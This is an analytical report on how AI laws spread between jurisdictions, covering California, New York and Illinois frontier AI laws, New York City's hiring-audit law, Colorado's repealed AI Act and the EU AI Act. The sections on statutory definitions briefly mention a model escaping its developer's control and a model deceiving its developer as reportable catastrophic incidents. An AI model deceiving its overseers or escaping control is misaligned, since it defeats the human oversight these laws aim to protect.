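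California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (100 trillion trillion). It also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier rules. Its "kill switch" provision required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

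Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to work out what California should do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended making companies disclose more about their models, having independent experts test those models, and protecting employees who report dangers.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's advice into law. An analysis for the California Legislature called it much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called the law "a model for the nation to follow".

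New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the entire bill with a text that matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won a few changes, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

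Illinois's law began in January 2025 as SB 315, a bill to make only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Senators later replaced the entire text with a frontier AI bill and passed it on 21 May 2026. The House passed it unanimously within days, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

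Later adopters are hard to find. In 2026, Connecticut legislators passed SB 5, a broad AI bill that includes duties for frontier developers above similar thresholds, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the think tank AEI, lists only California, New York and Illinois. Even if Connecticut counts as a fourth state, the law has spread at close to the normal pace. In April, legislators in Massachusetts, Michigan and Nebraska were also considering frontier bills, according to the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker*.

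### What each state copied and changed

| Provision | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten topics | Same ten topics, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
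| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

In a safety framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. The laws focus on catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

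Even the laws' minor provisions match. All three specify that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. Like the typographical errors that Walker found repeated across states' fair trade laws, this could hardly be a coincidence.

New York copied some of California's reasoning too. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with legislative findings, including that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but some don't report consistently enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats that finding with a few words changed. New York's legislators may well have agreed with it, but they didn't reach it through a new investigation of the companies.

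New York's sponsors did get some of their own ideas back into the law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" risks. New York also created an office to oversee developers, which fund the office and must disclose their owners to it.

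The sponsors had to give up more important provisions. Their bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, and it would have covered developers based on the cost of the computation they used rather than their revenue. City & State New York reports that the computation test would have covered developers with a lot of investment but little revenue, as well as some Chinese companies. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

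Illinois drew on both laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has California's whistleblower protections, which New York left out, and New York's 72-hour deadline, ownership filings and penalties. For the safety framework, it uses California's looser term, "approaches". The drafters evidently chose between the two texts clause by clause. That is more careful than copying one state's whole law, but they could compare only the wording because neither law had a track record.

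### What legislators could know at each signing

| Law | Signed | What earlier frontier laws had produced | First state report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | No earlier law | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | Nothing, since California's duties had not begun | From 1 January 2028 |
| New York's amendments | 27 March 2026 | Under three months of company documents | From 1 January 2028 |
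| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Six months of company documents | By 1 January 2029 |

California legislators had no earlier frontier law to study, but they had evidence about the problem. The expert report drew on research into what the models could do, and witnesses testified at hearings.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act 81 days after Newsom signed SB 53, before SB 53's requirements took effect. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, less than five months after those requirements began. They could read the frameworks and new-model reports that California required companies to publish. But the major developers had been publishing frameworks before any law required it, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 doesn't show that the company published it because of SB 53. To find out what changed under the law, a reader would have to compare the new version with the old one.

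The documents most likely to reveal a problem are confidential. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and must report critical safety incidents. California exempts these summaries and reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

As of early December 2026, no state report is due yet, and the public has only what companies publish about themselves. In January, California's emergency services office is due to start publishing yearly summaries of incidents, and the state's attorney general is due to start doing the same for whistleblowers' reports. The state's technology department must also advise whether the law's definitions, including the computation threshold, still fit the technology.

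Illinois legislators could have read the first of these reports if they had waited one more year, but they might not have learned much from it. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must usually have caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A report with no incidents could mean that the law works, that the danger was small, or that companies missed or concealed something.

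Illinois will take the longest to produce results. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days of receiving it. So the first audits will probably appear in 2028, about two years after Pritzker signed the law. The first state report will follow by January 2029, 30 months after the signing.

### Why Hochul wanted California's text

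Given these dates, no state could have learned from the results of another's law. But California's politicians did learn from SB 1047 how much regulation Newsom would accept. CSIS finds that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed and those closest to existing industry practice became law. Right-wing governments in Gilardi's study drew the same kind of political lesson from benefit cuts abroad.

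Hochul gave two reasons for changing the New York legislature's bill. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She also presented the final law as creating a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

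The unified benchmark suited the industry, which had been pressing for changes, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. When Hochul signed the bill, the business group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce "patchwork policy". Gounardes described the negotiation as a fight against technology and venture capital firms trying to write their own safety law.

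New York's use of California's text looks mostly like competition, since Governor Hochul was trying to reassure companies. Emulation probably contributed too, because she advertised the connection with California. The two are nearly impossible to separate here, because the text reassured companies by being the one California already had.

Coercion is harder to assess. A week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge them in court and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The threat may have made a familiar, milder law more attractive. But Hochul signed anyway, and publicly attacked the federal government for doing too little.

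### Why developers supported the copies

In Illinois, the bill's sponsors cited the dangers of AI and Congress's inaction. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Representative Daniel Didech cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. These are reasons to regulate AI, but they aren't evidence that California's approach works. Signing speeches are an incomplete record, though, and legislators may have discussed California's experience elsewhere.

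The same people also worked on more than one of the laws. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the Secure AI Project as one of three sponsors of SB 53, and the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the Illinois bill. CSIS calls the wider process "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups advise several governments at once. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report, also helped lead work on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. This resembles Tyler and Gerken's account of national groups carrying policies from state to state, except that here the regulated industry played a large part.

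OpenAI's name for its own strategy is "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, explains it on the company's behalf. OpenAI would prefer a single national framework, but until Congress passes one, states can create a national standard themselves "by passing laws that mirror one another". Lehane names three elements that each law should contain:

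- a safety framework, with published risk assessments
- reports of serious incidents
- independent audits

He warns that adding much else would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that drains money from safety work.

OpenAI had opposed similar state efforts before it endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). By then California's law, the one it most needed to worry about, was already in force. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can use nearly the same document in Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises companies to start from what they prepared for the earlier laws. Another similar law therefore adds little work for a developer, whereas a state that designed its own system could add a great deal. Supporting the similar law is a sensible way to prevent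 that, though OpenAI may also believe that the duties are good.

Others want each new state to add something. Bores said New York had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. Wisor called the Illinois law a huge step forward but wanted outsiders to have more say over whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, including its new audit requirement, and sent representatives to the signing. The bill went further than Anthropic's own proposal to legislators, which CSIS ranks among the lightest of the nine sets of frontier rules it compared.

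### Was the audit duty a lesson from California?

Illinois's audit requirement is the most likely example of one state learning from the others. California and New York let companies write their own safety frameworks and require no outside check that companies follow them. Illinois does require one, so its legislators may have noticed this gap in the earlier laws and filled it.

Illinois legislators may have noticed the gap in the earlier laws when they passed a requirement for outside evaluation, but legislators in New York and California had already considered one and dropped it. According to CSIS, New York's original bill included the requirement, and legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. The expert report had also recommended outside evaluation.

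The published accounts of the Illinois debate don't mention any company that broke its own framework in early 2026, or any official who couldn't tell whether one had. We would expect legislators to cite such a case if they had learned from how California's law worked. Instead, they heard about whether audits were practical. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

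The politics had changed more than the evidence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that campaigners had failed to secure audits in both earlier states, but then a key participant in the debate had a "sudden change of heart". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and only five senators voted against it. The news about Mythos may also have made legislators more willing to act.

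The argument for audits can't be a lesson from how SB 53 turned out, because it was just as good on the day Newsom signed the bill. Audits may still be sensible, since a legislator doesn't need data to see that nobody is checking a company's claims.

The audits will at least give other states something to learn from. An auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. But the audits will mainly test whether companies keep their promises, and as Wisor pointed out, a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

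### A national baseline, or an end to experiments?

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, because the core duties match but a company still has to deal with three agencies, two reporting deadlines and one audit requirement.

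In practice, the three laws are better described as a national framework. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market. Developers also release the same model everywhere, so a safety check done for California protects people in Texas as well. This may be one reason so few states have followed. If a fourth state passed the same law, its attorney general could enforce the rules, but companies would change little about how they build their models.

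The strictest deadline also tends to apply everywhere in practice. From January 2027, New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident involving a model they offer in the state. California allows 15 days, but that limit will hardly matter to a company that has already written its report for New York.

By passing nearly the same law, the three states gave up less opportunity to learn from one another than it might seem. Volden could compare children's health insurance programmes because each state ran its own for its own residents. Researchers can't compare frontier AI laws that way, because people in states with and without a law use the same models. Even if all three states had chosen different rules, researchers would have struggled to tell which rule had made a company more careful.

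The main loss is that legislators dropped some ideas before anyone tried them. No state will find out whether regulators can enforce a ban on releasing unsafe models, or whether computing cost identifies dangerous developers better than revenue does. If the $500 million revenue threshold is wrong, it is wrong in all three states. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

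Governments can still learn from an addition such as Illinois's audits, because it requires something of companies that the other states didn't. OpenAI now counts audits among its essential elements, but it wants states to stop there on frontier safety and experiment instead on matters such as child protection and AI education. Michigan's pending bill would continue the experiments on frontier safety. It would require audits and, like New York's original bill, cover developers based on how much they spend on computation. CSIS expects that legislators may remove both provisions before the bill passes, as New York's legislators did.

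## Have the first AI laws shown whether they work?

Two laws on automated decisions are older than the frontier laws, but neither has shown whether it reduces discrimination. New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. Researchers found that few employers visibly complied with it, and state auditors later found that the city did little to check. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before any company had to obey it.

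### What New York City requires of employers

Many employers use software to scan CVs and score or rank applicants. If the software learned from a company's past hiring, it may favour the kinds of people the company hired before, even if nobody intended that.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates in the city that they will use the tool. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day.

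The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects*

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate whether a hiring process discriminates. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the ratio. A rejected applicant could then use that figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

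Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a manager's opinion. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them has to audit it.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

For the academic study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 5% had posted an audit and 4% had posted a notice.

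These figures could be too high or too low. The researchers drew their sample partly from employers they already knew had posted audits, which would push the rate up. But the students missed some audits and could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Audits were hard to find. The researchers had found 14 employers' audits within a month of the law's start, but Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported only five companies' results in mid-September, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

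The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have a finished audit that it prefers to keep private. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem the researchers named "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

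### Why the published audits look so good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. These results may make hiring software look fairer than it is, because employers choose whether to publish and those with bad results have more reason not to.

Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half find bias. If 40% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 2% of those with bad results do, the public will see 20 good audits and one bad one.

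There is some evidence that employers withheld unfavorable audits. In a companion study, people at auditing firms told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. An employer's lawyers might well advise it to risk a city fine rather than publish evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination case.

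Employers also left 20% of the ratios out of their audits, because the city's rules let them omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing figures were for Indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two employers' audits may not be comparable.

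As a result, nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference. The city has no central register of audits that researchers could use to follow the ratios over time. One company said it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in the city, so the law has changed at least one employer's behaviour. But applicants benefited only if the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

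### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors went through the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

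Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. So the 17 problems were among the employers making the most visible effort to comply. The auditors' check doesn't show how many other employers should have published something.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because it relied mostly on complaints, which had little chance of reaching it. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never got to the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Most applicants also have no way of knowing that a tool rejected them.

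The city agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better training and closer checks of published audits. Citing a lack of resources, it refused to look into why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells advice on these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the figures they report agree with DLA Piper's.

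### Twenty-five months to a first finding

Local Law 144 has gone further round the learning loop than the other AI laws described so far, apart from the election deepfake laws that judges struck down. These are its dates, counting from December 2021:

| Step | Dates | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage to enforcement | December 2021 to July 2023 | 19 | 19 |
| Enforcement to first posted audits | July to August 2023 | 1 | 20 |
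| Posted audits to published findings | August 2023 to January 2024 | 5 | 25 |
| Findings to action by another government | No clear case | Unknown | Unknown |

The invented chatbot rule took 27 months to reach the same point, but its survey measured whether the rule had achieved its purpose, while the study of Local Law 144 measured only whether employers had posted documents. The third step is still unfinished for the law's effect on discrimination, five years after the law passed.

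Three-quarters of the 25 months went by before the city enforced the law. It took effect on 1 January 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which didn't start enforcing it until 5 July. The department first had to define the law's terms. CIO Dive reported that it proposed rules in September 2022, revised them after a hearing in November, and changed them again after a second hearing in January. Once enforcement began, the Cornell researchers used volunteers with an hour's training and needed only about six months to collect data and publish their findings.

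Other governments have had those findings since January 2024. "We now know more of the failure points," said Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers (quoted in NYSSCPA, *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short*, 2024). Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, offered the results in *New Research* as lessons for lawmakers in Europe, Washington and the states. The researchers recommended that laws define a hiring tool by what it does, regardless of how the employer says it uses the results, and require employers to send audits in a standard format to one public register. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) gave other cities and states further advice, based on their experience building software to run the audits.

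There is much less evidence that governments acted on these findings. New York City agreed to improve its enforcement only after the state audit, 48 months after its law passed. The best candidate elsewhere is Colorado. Its 2024 law applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which left companies room to argue that their tools didn't count. The 2026 replacement covers any tool that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. That change is consistent with the researchers' recommendation, but published accounts of it don't mention New York. If Colorado did learn from New York, it took 53 months from the passage of New York's law.

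### How Colorado's law ended before it started

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education or healthcare. Developers of these systems and businesses using them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Senator Robert Rodriguez, one of its main sponsors, said the law would ensure that companies used AI responsibly, according to Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024).

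Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, was much less sure. He signed the bill "with reservations", called it a "complex compliance regime", and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports. They had almost two years to do so, and then took longer:

| Date | Event | When the duties would begin |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs SB 24-205 | 1 February 2026 |
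| August 2025 | Legislators delay the law in a special session | 30 June 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues to block the law | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A judge suspends enforcement | After a ruling on xAI's request |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

The wait between the first signature and the first duty has grown from 20 months to 31.

xAI argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). It also claimed that the law was too vague, interfered with trade between states and denied people equal protection, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. The U.S. Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, as part of a wider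 federal campaign against state AI laws.

No judge has ruled on xAI's arguments against Colorado's 2024 law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order suspending enforcement followed a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and the state's own attorney general. Legislators elsewhere got only one company's arguments from the Colorado case, whereas the judge who blocked California's election deepfake law 15 days after it took effect gave reasons they could read.

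The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so Colorado may have to wait until after January to enforce its new law. The case was still open in October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### What Colorado removed and kept

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Removed |
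| Run a risk management programme | Yes | Removed |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | Removed |
| Give deployers technical documentation | Yes | Kept in a simpler form |
| Tell people that a system will help decide about them | Yes | Kept, with less detail |
| Let people challenge a decision | Yes | Kept, with human review where "commercially reasonable" |

In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) count the first three among the old law's most burdensome requirements. Under the new law, a business that turns someone down must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

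The new law is stricter than the old one in some ways. It removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, and it stops developers and deployers from using contracts to pass on responsibility for discrimination, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. Goodwin expects some companies to keep testing their systems anyway, so that they can defend themselves if someone sues. That is plausible for a large lender with a legal department, but less so for a small employer that bought its software.

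Removing impact assessments will make the law harder to evaluate. The assessments would have created a yearly record of how each system treated different groups, even if companies did not publish them. Companies must still keep records of their compliance for three years. The attorney general may be able to use these to check whether companies sent the right notices, but not whether their software discriminates.

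Colorado's legislators did plan for some measurement in a chatbot law they passed the same spring. Chatbot operators must report every year to the attorney general, who can demand any figures needed to judge whether the operators' safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### What other states took from Colorado

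Pluribus News suggested in 2024 that Colorado's law could be a framework for other states, and legislators in several of them were already working on similar bills. Colorado's bill grew out of a group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Similar bills elsewhere may therefore have come from the same group rather than being copied from Colorado's law.

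Connecticut's Senate passed such a bill in the spring of 2024, but it died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The bill died days before Polis signed Colorado's, so its failure can't have been a reaction to what happened there.

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, and that the bill's "rigid framework" would be especially hard on small firms and start-ups. Polis had also worried about the effect on the industry. Youngkin was predicting the bill's effects, because Colorado's law was still almost a year from its planned start and there were no results to cite.

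In Texas, the first version of a major AI bill would have placed duties much like Colorado's on businesses that use high-risk systems, but legislators dropped most of those duties. The version that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 bans a short list of practices, such as building AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. An employer that unintentionally uses a biased tool faces little legal risk under it. The change in the text could mean that legislators saw the trouble in Colorado and decided to avoid it, or that Texan businesses persuaded them without Colorado's example.

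Connecticut finally passed a broad AI law in 2026, and Governor Lamont signed it on 2 June, 19 days after Colorado replaced its own. Mills reports that since October, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system. They must also disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI was a reason for the job losses. Illinois similarly amended its human rights law to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate illegally, according to Goodwin.

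Both states built on their existing discrimination law, much as most states extended their bans on intimate images to cover deepfakes. Legislators seem to find this easier than creating a separate system of risk programmes and assessments. Goodwin sees a general move away from sprawling AI laws towards narrower ones, and Colorado's experience probably contributed to it. But the governors cited costs they expected, which doesn't show how much Colorado's experience influenced them.

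Colorado's first AI law remains a political symbol even though it was repealed in May 2026. In July, the Trump administration still singled it out in a proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Was dropping the law the lesson?

Defenders of the 2024 law can fairly say that Colorado replaced it before testing it. No applicant ever received a notice under the law, no company had to complete an assessment, and no judge ruled on the duty of reasonable care. If another state now rejects that duty because "Colorado tried it and it failed", its legislators will have learned something false. Consumer groups still want tougher regulation, and in October 2026 the privacy group EPIC and two others asked for stronger rules under the replacement.

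The costs are also still mostly predictions. In June 2026 the Colorado Attorney General (2026) was asking the public for information about what the new law would cost businesses. Four months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained that the state had still not published any quantitative analysis. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months to prepare after the state publishes its final rules. If the old law had been in force for even a year, the state could have based an estimate on real costs.

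The law's critics would answer that a law can be shown to be badly drafted before it takes effect. Some of this law's faults were visible in the text. For example, it covered decisions about lending and healthcare but exempted many of the organisations that make those decisions, which Goodwin says caused a lot of confusion. Businesses and officials had two years to study the text, and a bipartisan committee then recommended the changes that became the new law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described Polis's signing statement as "a cautionary tale for other states" within a month of the signing.

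The votes also suggest that the federal threat was not the only reason legislators changed their minds. The original bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22, with a half-dozen Democrats against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The replacement passed both chambers overwhelmingly. Polis had asked for changes, and legislators had delayed the law, months before President Trump's order of December 2025 and xAI's lawsuit. Still, the replacement came only 17 days after the judge suspended enforcement, so the lawsuit may have ended a two-year argument.

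The critics are right about the drafting, and other states can learn from that without waiting for results. They can also learn how much resistance to expect. But the critics also claim more broadly that the burden of the duties would have outweighed their benefits, and we can't judge that without an estimate of how much discrimination the duties would have prevented. No such estimate exists for Colorado, or for New York City, where the law did take effect.

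Evidence of whether Colorado's replacement law works may not come soon. If the law starts on time and researchers work as quickly as they did in New York, they could publish a first count of businesses' notices in the summer of 2027, 38 months after Polis signed the original law. Like the Cornell students, they would be unable to tell whether a business with no notice on its website was breaking the law or just didn't use the software. The attorney general could find out by investigating without waiting for complaints.

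## Do AI laws spread from one country to another?

Several governments have borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. South Korea and Vietnam passed laws with a similar structure, while Japan and the United Kingdom chose lighter approaches. The governments that borrowed from the Act could not have known whether its central duties work, because those duties, which cover AI used for purposes such as hiring and lending, have not taken effect. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027.

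The AI Act applies in all 27 EU countries and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as "social scoring" by governments. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. For chatbots and deepfake generators, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose models.

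### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on rules outside its borders the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the AI Act, then a proposal, would have such an effect. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules even in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments put EU-style rules into their own laws. Only the de jure effect is policy diffusion, because the de facto effect doesn't require any other government to adopt anything.

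A company that sells in Europe already has to pay for an EU-compliant product, and it can either sell that product everywhere or keep a separate version for the rest of the world. Suppose a separate version of a hiring tool would cost $2 million a year to maintain, while selling only the compliant version would lose the company $1 million a year outside Europe. The company is better off with one version, so job applicants in Canada get the European safeguards. If selling only the compliant version would lose it $3 million a year instead, the company keeps two versions and the Canadian applicants don't get those safeguards.

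Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a de facto effect mainly where it is expensive to make different versions of a product for different regions, as with medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where companies tend to serve one region.

They also described four ways in which EU rules could reach other governments:

- A government copies the EU's text because it seems to solve a shared problem.
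- The EU gets its ideas into international standards.
- Companies that already comply lobby for the same rules at home, where their rivals don't yet have to.
- The EU rewards countries that match its rules.

Like Shipan and Volden, they did not count copying a law as learning if it happened before the law had produced any results. They expected the EU's requirements for high-risk systems to spread most, particularly to countries that trade heavily with the EU. They also thought China was more likely to follow than the United States, where any copying would probably start in the states.

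### Fifty years of data protection laws

People who expected the AI Act to spread usually had the EU's data protection law in mind. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). Countries have adopted these laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

Not all data protection laws outside Europe are modelled on the EU's. The EU's first such law, a 1995 directive, itself drew on a 1981 treaty from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members. To isolate the EU's influence, a 2012 study looked for ten features that were in the directive but not in the treaty or in earlier international guidelines. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 19 of the 33 non-European laws in the study had at least seven of these features, and 13 had at least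 nine. This is good evidence of borrowing from the EU, though the evidence took 17 years to build up.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, influenced other countries more quickly. In 2019 and 2020, 13 countries passed their first data privacy laws and another 13 updated theirs, and the GDPR influenced almost all of these laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds the GDPR's influence in the first comprehensive privacy laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India.

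But the EU gave other countries a strong incentive to copy the GDPR. Companies can send personal data out of the EU freely only if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects data adequately. CEPA, a think tank, says many countries chose European-style rules partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and then received the Commission's approval. This is closer to competition or mild coercion than to learning, because countries are rewarded for matching the EU's rules whether or not those rules protect anyone.

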